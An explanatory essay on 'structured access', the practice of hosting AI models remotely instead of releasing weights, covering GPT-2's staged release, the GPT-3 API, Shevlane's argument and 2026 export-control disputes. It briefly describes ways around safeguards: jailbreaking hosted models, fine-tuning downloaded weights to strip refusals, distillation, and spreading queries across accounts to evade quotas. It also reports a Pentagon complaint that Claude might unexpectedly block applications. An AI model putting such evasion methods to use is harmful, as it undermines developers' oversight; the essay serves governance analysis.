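# Structured access: governing AI by controlling how models are used instead of handing them over

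## How AI models reach users, and how the idea arose between 2019 and 2022

Structured access is a way of releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and people use it remotely, under conditions the developer sets. Users can send requests and read the answers, but they do not get the means to alter the model or build their own version of it. This is meant to give the developer some control over how people use the model, some protection against copying, and the option of closing access later. The name comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), a book chapter on AI governance. When Shevlane wrote it, the AI company OpenAI had been running a service of this kind for about a year and a half.

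The main alternative to structured access is to publish the model for anyone to download.

### Models, weights and hosting

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers build it by training a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, rather than by writing its rules by hand. The network is a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. When an output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths slightly to make later outputs better. These strengths are numbers called weights, and by the end they hold most of what training has put into the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions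 of US dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing.

In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's weights online. People can then run the model on their own machines, study it, change it and pass it on. A small team can adapt it to a minority language that no large company serves, and a firm with sensitive data can use it without sending that data to anybody. The developer cannot see or stop any of this. Download sites can take down the copies they host, which deters casual users, but people who saved a copy still have it. Bengio and colleagues call such a release irreversible.

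With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. People send requests through a website or app, and software sends them through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for exchanging messages between programs. The server runs the model and returns only the answer. Because every request passes through these servers, the host can keep records, block some requests, limit how many it accepts from each customer, close accounts, or replace the model with a corrected version for everyone at once.

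Much of this control lies outside the model's weights. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A filter that catches harmful requests is part of the system around the model, so someone who downloads only the weights runs the model without it.

A model can also be trained further on new examples after its release. This is called fine-tuning, and it can change the model's behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts. A malicious user who has the weights can fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an API, where the customer supplies the examples and the developer runs the training.

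Hosting a model does not fully protect it from copying or misuse. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can give the student some of the teacher's ability. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Users can also jailbreak a hosted model by phrasing requests so that it does what its safeguards should prevent.

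The developer also does not always deal directly with the person making a request. An operator is a business that builds a product on a hosted model, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, and passes along its users' requests. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve medicine or research but can also help somebody do harm. The text of a request may not show which use the person intends.

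### GPT-2 and staged release

Companies were already routinely selling hosted AI, such as image recognition and software that judges the mood of a text, when researchers first proposed hosting as a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues (2018) described the idea in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and called it central access licensing. Users would access certain capabilities through secure, remote data centres, while the provider would keep the underlying code private and set terms of use.

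Brundage and colleagues thought this arrangement could protect against misuse in two ways. A provider could limit the speed of use, which would hamper some large-scale abuse, and terms banning malicious use would give it clear grounds for legal action. The drawback they named is that the arrangement keeps a breakthrough from well-intentioned researchers as well as bad actors. They left open how well a provider can tell which uses are malicious, and how well an outsider can extract a model by studying only its answers.

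OpenAI took a different route the following year. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (essentially, weights). It could continue any opening with a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that concerned OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

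OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers had the skill to reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It hoped to keep their number small at first and to give the field time to talk.

In May, OpenAI began calling the experiment "staged release." It would publish a family of models one size at a time, so that people could study each before the next came out, and meanwhile share the larger versions with selected partners.

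| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the smallest version |
| May | 355 million | Published the second version and began sharing the two largest with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published the third version, with a template legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model, weights included, with a tool for detecting its text |

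(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table follows its later figures.)

In August OpenAI reported a test by Cornell University researchers in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to use, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. Generated text also looked hard to detect, since OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time and existing methods had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s.

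By November the Cornell group had credibility scores for three sizes of GPT-2: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. It did so although a team studying terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and generated synthetic propaganda for each.

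OpenAI also said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said this had made it confident enough to publish the full weights. This is weak support for the decision, because OpenAI could not see what people did with their downloaded copies and had acknowledged in 2019 that it could not be aware of every threat.

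It is just as hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Several other groups followed OpenAI's lead. The company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar system called GROVER. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models.

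Critics had objected from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted the worry about misuse but opposed withholding the model, arguing that restricting access suits only certain kinds of dangerous technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before the public could examine it, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

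### The debate over publication norms

OpenAI had asked AI researchers to agree on "publication norms", meaning shared expectations about which results, code and models to make public, and when. The request went against the field's strong norms of openness, which Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) described in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research*. They saw good reasons for these norms, since openness spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists build on one another's work. They also pointed out that biology and computer security had been dealing with the problem of dual-use research for years. They found the AI community divided over GPT-2.

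The precedent people turned to most readily was computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find because doing so pushes the software's maker to fix them and warns its users. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether that reasoning applies to AI. A publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse, and the balance between the two varies so much between fields that one field's rule may be wrong for another. They concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. For example, no software update protects readers from convincing fake text generated by GPT-2. They compared the fields only on misuse, and granted that most of the wider consequences of scientific openness are good.

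*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers on whether firms, universities and governments should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing a result. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety and among those who gave it higher priority. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly on how much it matters to share the various parts of a research project, which is a little surprising because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy.

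The most organised attempt at an answer came from the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. It hosted a dinner on the subject with OpenAI in the months after the GPT-2 announcement, then began a joint project on publication norms. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) reported a wide range of opinion. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work lay outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. People who agreed on the goal often disagreed strongly about how to weigh open inquiry against possible harm.

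Its six recommendations, published in May 2021, asked researchers to report more about each project, including its likely consequences, and to make discussing those consequences normal. They asked research leaders to review consequences earlier and to praise staff who spot bad ones. They also asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

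All six cover research before it is published, and none covers the public's use of a finished model. The Partnership on AI listed common rules for deploying products among the work still to do, though one such product had already been available for almost a year.

### GPT-3 behind an API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a service built on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. This time it did not publish the weights for any size of the model. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an API and received text back.

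OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. The first was commercial, as selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford the API. The third was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could start with narrow access and broaden it over time, but nobody can adjust access to a published model if it turns out to have harmful applications.

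OpenAI set fairly strict conditions on access. The service began as a private beta that people had to apply to join, and customers had to pass a review before launching an application. The review asked how risky the application was, who its end users were and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI worried most about open-ended tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred products that kept a person in the loop, filtered the output, limited its length or held the model to one topic.

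OpenAI said it would end access for uses that caused or were meant to cause harm, including harassment, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It said it would also cut off applications with too few safeguards against misuse by end users, which made operators responsible for how people used their applications.

An extremist group with the GPT-2 weights could have repeated the propaganda experiment in private. To do the same with GPT-3, the group would have had to apply for access, pass a review and send its requests to computers that OpenAI could monitor. Customers could still train GPT-3 on their own examples, but they did so through OpenAI's service.

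The drawback that Brundage and colleagues had foreseen also appeared. Tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's programme for academic researchers, and at first OpenAI admitted very few of them.

Running the API also let OpenAI see how people misused its models, which it could not have done with GPT-2. Looking back over roughly two years, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Developers of downloaded models have to wait for outsiders to notice misuse.

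### Shevlane's definition

Shevlane, who had worked on the publication question with Dafoe, posted the first version of his chapter in January 2022. It used the term "structured capability access". He shortened this to "structured access" in the April 2022 revision, and that name remained in use.

Shevlane started from a dilemma, which he described in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the chapter. If a laboratory publishes a model, outsiders can study it and put it to good use, but the laboratory loses any way of knowing about risky applications or preventing them. If it shares nothing, it avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot gain the understanding they need to make the model safe, and the model's benefits go to waste. Many of the most capable models of the preceding year had not been shared.

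Under structured access, the developer arranges "controlled, arm's length interactions" between people and the AI system instead of disseminating the system itself. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to the ones people can use safely. That takes two families of controls:

- **Use controls** limit who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software, as with a filter, or into the procedure for getting access, as with OpenAI's application reviews. One of OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 banned targeted political advertising, and OpenAI could enforce it by monitoring customers and cutting off those who broke it.
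- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from altering the model, or from building their own version, in order to escape the use controls.

Use controls depend on the others, because a filter achieves little if the user can delete it or run a copy of the model without it. This is why Shevlane preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own hardware, where the user can take it apart. He called structured access most effective in the cloud but did not make the cloud part of the definition, so weaker forms that run elsewhere can also count.

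Later in 2022, Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Anyone with the leaked copy could then use the model without whatever limits the hosted version had.

Shevlane's definition of structured access includes the GPT-3 API but not the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI chose what information to publish at each stage of that release, but anyone who downloaded a version could use it however they liked. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure. The research partners who got the larger versions early were bound by agreements, but they still received the model itself.

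This distinction led Shevlane to propose that AI developers ask how they should structure access, rather than what they should publish, as the publication norms debate had asked. He saw AI software as a tool people can use at a distance as well as information they can possess. Under the older question, a developer can publish everything, publish a part, wait, or publish nothing. Shevlane's question allows many more options, because a developer can give different people different kinds of access to the same model and can change that access later.

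Shevlane suggested giving researchers special logins that would let them see more of a model's inner workings than paying customers can. They could also study copies saved at earlier points in training, or send their own analysis code to the developer's servers and get back only the results, much as some medical researchers work with confidential health records. If a model turned out to do serious damage, the developer could restrict the service or withdraw it. Shevlane saw this as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear.

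He thought the GPT-3 service could be improved. OpenAI alone decided which applications to allow, and he suggested that it might hand those decisions to a trusted, neutral third party, and that government regulation might follow.

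## The central argument: lending a tool instead of handing over information

Shevlane's argument starts from the idea that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights. On a suitable computer, they can also use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Hosting a model lets people use it without giving them the weights. *Structured access* compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

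Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The same know-how serves good and harmful ends.
2. A developer cannot disclose a portion of it that allows only the good ones.
3. Once a developer has disclosed it, nobody can recall it, and it spreads.
4. People can use a model without the developer disclosing it.
5. Whoever hosts the model can attach conditions to each use.

Therefore, for dual-use models, hosted access gives more control than selective disclosure.

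The argument concludes only that hosting a model gives its developer more control than publishing it. This can be true even if hosting leaks some information, as long as it leaks less than publication and the developer can still react. Someone could accept the whole argument and still publish a model because they think the benefits of openness matter more.

### Why partial disclosure fails

Shevlane uses "dual-use" to cover more than direct misuse. Even a model built purely for good ends is dual-use if its users have the weights and can fine-tune it. How much this matters depends on how much harm the model could do. If the worst anyone can do with it is a nuisance, the argument may be sound and still give its developer little reason to host it instead of releasing the weights.

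The claim that no safe portion exists depends on a difference between facts and instructions. Selective disclosure works for facts. A government can announce how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other details private, and a sniffer dog can reveal that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. A weapon blueprint is different, because anyone who understands it well enough to use it for good can also use it for harm. Shevlane says there is no "sweet spot", because people know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like.

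The paper's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot from 2019. Its replies were often offensive or biased, which worried the researchers who built it, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text from it. Without that code, the model could not produce any replies, polite or offensive. But people could find substitutes online, and anyone who did had the whole chatbot.

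The omission failed because the missing code was as necessary for a harmless reply as for an insulting one. Withholding it could only filter people by how hard they were willing to search for code. Shevlane allows that the more persistent people may have been more responsible on average. That is a weak safeguard, since a determined harasser can search as well as a student can. The smaller versions of GPT-2 had a similar flaw, because they wrote less convincing fake news but were also worse at everything else.

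A developer might do better by keeping the model from learning the dangerous ability at all, for instance by removing medical text from the training data to prevent medical diagnosis. If that worked, the published model would be the safe portion that Shevlane says a developer cannot disclose. He answers that people who hold the weights can train the missing ability back in. That takes data, skill and computing power, so his claim depends on how easily people can retrain a model. He describes experimental ways to make this harder, such as adding weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them. If such a method became reliable, developers could publish a model while withholding some of its dangerous abilities. Shevlane did not expect this soon, and called control over software on other people's computers an uphill struggle.

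Shevlane's claim also allows some openness about how a model works. He wants developers to share findings about its inner workings that could be valuable to safety researchers but would be of little help to anyone trying to rebuild it.

The claim that a released model cannot be recalled is the best supported of the five steps, and the Stable Diffusion leak is one example of how a file spreads. Shevlane adds that this matters so much for new technology because a model's effects depend partly on things that change after its release, such as the other tools people can combine it with. A developer may therefore have good grounds for publishing a model and later wish it had not. A partial exception is software that stops working when a licence key expires, although users may find a way around the key.

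But an answer from a hosted model is also impossible to recall once the user has it.

### What the answers give away

People can sometimes clearly benefit from a model without receiving it. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2, its model of protein structure, and gave biologists the predictions to help them study COVID-19. It did not even build an interface for them to use the model.

Those results were still information, and so is every answer a language model gives. This is the most serious problem for the argument, and it takes two forms. First, a rival who collects enough answers can use them to distill the model. Second, a single answer can itself be dangerous. If a hosted model explains how to make a poison, the user now has the procedure and can pass it on, so everything Shevlane says about the dangers of disclosing know-how applies to that answer. A model that can teach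 chemistry raises this second problem, which doesn't arise in his own examples of finishing an essay and classifying posts.

A defender of hosting can reply that publishing a file releases the whole model at once, while a host answers one request at a time and can read the requests, count them and stop answering. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries to curb what he calls model stealing. A rival who trains a model on the answers also has to pay for the training, and the new model may capture only some of the original's abilities. A host can refuse a request about poison and still answer the next one about household chemicals. This at least roughly achieves the separation between good and bad uses that the DialoGPT researchers wanted.

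Quotas give only partial protection against copying. They make it harder to collect a model's answers, but a rival can spread its requests over many accounts, and quotas help less when a student model needs fewer examples. They hardly help at all against dangerous answers, because one answer may be enough to do harm. The host has to recognise a dangerous request before replying, and a good jailbreak can prevent that.

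So the fourth step is true only in a weaker form. People can use a model while receiving part of what it contains, in portions that the host can see and cut off. This weaker claim still supports Shevlane's comparison, because a person with the weights can get the same poison recipe unobserved and can copy the model exactly instead of approximating it. But it doesn't show that hosting keeps dangerous knowledge from getting out.

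The claim that a host can attach conditions is easier to defend, and one of Shevlane's examples shows what these conditions can add. A business wants to use GPT-3 for a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. Its software places each user's question at the end of a template with a few sample exchanges, including one that politely refuses a question about a US presidential election. GPT-3 continues the pattern and, with luck, refuses other off-topic questions. OpenAI can also look at incoming prompts and notice if the business has turned its mathematics tutor into a general chatbot.

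Still, a host that can attach conditions may choose poor ones, or none. Many university laboratories also cannot afford hosting, so Shevlane suggested a shared service that would host models for many developers. And some models have to run where people use them, such as those that steer self-driving cars, which cannot depend on an internet connection.

A host's control is also available to anyone with power over the host, including a government.

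### Does answering a prompt export the model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off for everyone because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. Commerce acted under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of the law as unprecedented. The order turned Shevlane's distinction into the legal question of whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has exported the model or only let somebody use it.

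The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a company in Ohio releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, this legally counts as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border.

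A deemed export therefore requires a "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when somebody passes these on in speech or writing. In 2016 BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it would be "a considerable stretch" to call a conversation with the chatbot Fable a release of the model, because the user sees the replies but never the weights, architecture or source code.

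BIS had also told cloud companies for years that remote use was not an export. BIS (2009) advised that a company renting out computing power provides a service outside the regulations, since it does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The company did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. The advice made an exception for companies that knew they were directly helping with certain missile work, or with chemical or biological weapons.

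Five years later, a company asked BIS about software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reasoned that "there is no export of software" because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist answer to a "tricky metaphysical question". A foreigner who edits a picture with Photoshop on an American server can do everything that someone with an installed copy can, apart from a slight delay if the connection is poor. But on BIS's view, only the person who received the program has received an export. BIS's reasoning is very close to Shevlane's distinction between a tool and information, though it concerned ordinary software and came long before he wrote about AI.

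The cloud opinions apply less clearly to a language model. The Photoshop user gets back an edited version of their own picture, but a person who asks Fable about a flaw in a computer network may get back knowledge they did not have. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014 when it added that "there may be export of technology" in such a case, even without an export of software.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

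- **The weights.** They fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach the company's foreign employees and leave ordinary users alone.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology if they are necessary for developing or using a controlled item. An answer certainly reaches the user, so there would be no difficulty about release.
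- **Any use of the model.** The order seemed to go this far, and here the legal basis is weakest. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too poor for anything less than a complete ban to work, and the two sides disagreed about the filters.

The theory that a model's answers are themselves know-how reflects the objection to Shevlane. Harvard Law Review doubts that the theory can justify this order. Commerce named the two models but did not identify a class of answers or a controlled item that the answers would help to build. Answers that nobody has yet requested also look like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

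The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to release if foreign laboratories can use distillation to rebuild the model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic would struggle to deny this danger, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract abilities from its models in this way.

The reply in Harvard Law Review relies on how the regulations treat ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answer one.

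The comparison is good, and it even understates Anthropic's case in one respect, because someone with the object code has the entire program, while a Fable user has no part of the model. But it helps only with foreigners inside the United States, where the deemed-export rule applies. Sending a controlled program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code, so for users abroad Anthropic would have to rely on the cloud opinions. Distillation is also a practical concern if laboratories are already doing it on a large scale. It gives them a new model with similar abilities, and it is unclear whether a court would regard that as the same technology.

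Oddly, this dispute concerns hosted models. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and when BIS first put model weights under export control, in January 2025, it covered only certain advanced models whose weights were not public. Export law may therefore pose less risk to a developer that releases its model to everyone than to one that keeps it on its own servers.

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. The bill keeps the existing meaning of "export" and adds a separate category, "remote access". This covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The government could then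 regulate the use of a tool without claiming that anyone had handed it over. US sanctions law already works somewhat like this. As Export Law Blog pointed out, an American company that lets somebody in Iran use its hosted software may be exporting a forbidden service even if it exports no software.

The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. But Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the wording is broad, and BIS would have to write rules specifying which items it covered. Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about what existing law covers. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's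 *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says cautiously that the present statute "does not explicitly address" remote access.

The question appears to be unsettled as of early December 2026. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argues that the order goes beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). There is no sign of a ruling. The House approved the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and the bill went to a Senate committee. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging its passage on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the Senate does not seem to have acted since.

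BIS (2026) did issue a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips and servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS thus restricts remote use through a condition on the sale of the hardware, without having to decide whether remote use is itself an export. The same rule formally abolished the control category for model weights, which the government had stopped enforcing in May 2025. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists covers a foreigner sending a prompt to a hosted model.

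## How structured access differs from secrecy, open release and the cases in between

The dispute over Fable came down to whether a person who sends a prompt to a hosted model has received the model or only used it. A hosted chatbot is one of the easier cases. Developers also send weights to approved scientists, build models into phones and install them on military networks, and it is less obvious how much control they keep. Four questions help to place any such arrangement:

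1. Who holds the weights?
2. Can people outside the developer use the model's abilities?
3. Can the developer, or whoever hosts the model for it, set conditions on each use and enforce them?
4. Can the developer or host withdraw access later?

Under structured access, the developer or its host holds the weights. Outsiders can use the model, and the developer can enforce conditions on that use and withdraw access. Keeping a model secret gives its developer complete control, but nobody else benefits from it. An open release lets outsiders use the model, but the developer can no longer enforce conditions or withdraw access.

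The table applies the questions to some harder cases, with the original GPT-3 service for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights? | Can outsiders use it? | Conditions on each use? | Can the developer withdraw it? | Structured access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API, 2020 | OpenAI | Yes, if approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2's smaller versions | Anyone who downloads them | Yes | No | No | No, selective disclosure |
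| AlphaFold 2 predictions for COVID-19 proteins | DeepMind | Only the published predictions | No, though DeepMind chose the proteins | Not once published | Borderline |
| Weights sent to approved applicants | Each recipient | Yes, if approved | On paper | On paper | No |
| Weights published under a restrictive licence | Anyone who downloads them | Yes | On paper | On paper | No |
| Model inside a phone or car | The device's owner | Yes | Only those built in | Sometimes, as when a licence key expires | At best a weak form |
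| Model in a customer's own or classified data centre | The customer | Only the customer | By contract, plus those built in | By contract | Mostly no |
| Model used only inside its company | The company | No | No outside use to control | No outside access to withdraw | No, secrecy |

Even the last row is not quite absolute. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind, published a 27-page report on its private model, IsoDDE, in February 2026. The report gives impressive results for predicting how strongly potential drugs bind to proteins, but little detail on how to achieve them. "We know nothing of the details," the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Still, rivals now know what is possible, and Isomorphic uses versions of the model in its work with pharmaceutical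 companies.

### When the weights leave the developer

Sending weights only to approved people resembles structured access in requiring an application, but it gives the developer less control over how the model is used. In November 2024 Isomorphic Labs announced the release of code and weights for AlphaFold 3, a model of how proteins interact with other molecules, for academic use. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits the weights to non-commercial work and leaves each decision to Google's "sole discretion". Recipients may share the weights only within their own organisation. Each file carries a unique identifier, which could help Google trace a leak. But Google cannot see what a scientist does with the file, and cannot disable it.

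Sharing a model only with vetted researchers carries a considerable risk of leaks. Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Solaiman had warned that month in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that researchers share things within their own circles and that a developer cannot fully monitor this, but still considered vetting a useful barrier. That seems right for a model that does a little harm each time a careless person uses it, but vetting is much less useful when a single leak would do serious harm.

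A licence can set conditions without vetting users. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) covers the weights of a model that interprets DNA. Google may end a user's rights at any time, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of the model "to the extent feasible". This is difficult, partly because users may pass the weights on to other non-commercial organisations, so Google may not know who has them.

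Licences give a developer grounds to sue, but the developer has to find out about a breach and pay for the case. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. Shevlane treated licences as something developers could use alongside structured access, not as part of it.

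When a model runs on a phone or in a car, the developer can build the conditions of use into the product. Augmented-reality video filters, for example, often run on a copy of the model stored on the phone. Shevlane would count this as structured access if the built-in limits hold and the owner cannot easily alter the model. Even then, the developer cannot directly see how people use it.

Installing a model in a customer's data centre can cut the developer off in the same way, even when the customer is a large institution with a detailed contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The Pentagon has also used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, and a dispute over that arrangement shows which kinds of conditions still hold once a model is installed on a customer's network.

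Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. An official also complained that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications, which would be a restriction in the model's behavior rather than a contract term like the others. A refusal that comes from training is part of the weights and goes wherever they go, but the developer has to decide on it in advance.

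The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the company was interfering in military decisions. Anthropic replied in court in April that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had reason to stress this, since the government's case relied on its having such control. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) describes the brief as saying that Anthropic no longer has access to the model after deployment.

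If so, the Pentagon, as the customer, now controls which of its staff use Claude and for what, and Anthropic can only object under the contract. Two months later, Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had kept those models on servers it could control.

### Publishing answers instead of the model

DeepMind's COVID-19 work is an odd case because DeepMind published its model's predictions without releasing the weights. In early 2020 AlphaFold 2 was unreleased, and nobody knew the structures of several of the new coronavirus's proteins. On 4 March DeepMind posted predictions for six of them under an open licence that let anyone use the results (DeepMind, *Computational predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19*, 2020). It had first shown the predictions to biologists at the Francis Crick Institute in London, who encouraged it to publish.

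In June a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, published an experimental structure of one of the six, a protein called ORF3a. Kahn (2020) wrote in *DeepMind's new protein-folding A.I.* that the DeepMind scientist who compared it with AlphaFold 2's prediction could see the system had "pretty much nailed it". DeepMind itself, however, reported that the prediction it had ranked as most likely put some parts of the protein in the wrong place, while its second choice agreed very well with the experiment.

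Biologists could check the predictions this way, but they could not ask the model about another protein. *Structured access* still groups the case with cloud services because the model ran on hardware its users did not possess. This stretches the definition, since the users never interacted with the model. DeepMind controlled what it published but had no control afterwards, much like anyone who publishes a scientific paper.

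How much outsiders lose by this depends on how many answers they need. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) later published predicted structures for nearly every catalogued protein. EMBL's *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* describes them as freely and openly available. A biologist who only wants the shape of a known protein hardly needs the model any more. Nobody could do the same for a chatbot, because there is no catalogue of everything people might ask it.

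### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* in 2023 to map the ground between secrecy and openness. She based it on systems that developers had announced from 2018 to 2022, and gave six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and the public may not know it exists.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks between them.
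3. **Hosted.** People use the model through a simple interface, such as a website.
4. **Cloud or API.** Software can query the model, and customers can sometimes fine-tune it.
5. **Downloadable.** People can get the model itself, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open.** Everything is available, including data and code.

More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to study but give the developer less control over the risks. Solaiman treats "gating", or limiting access to selected people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads.

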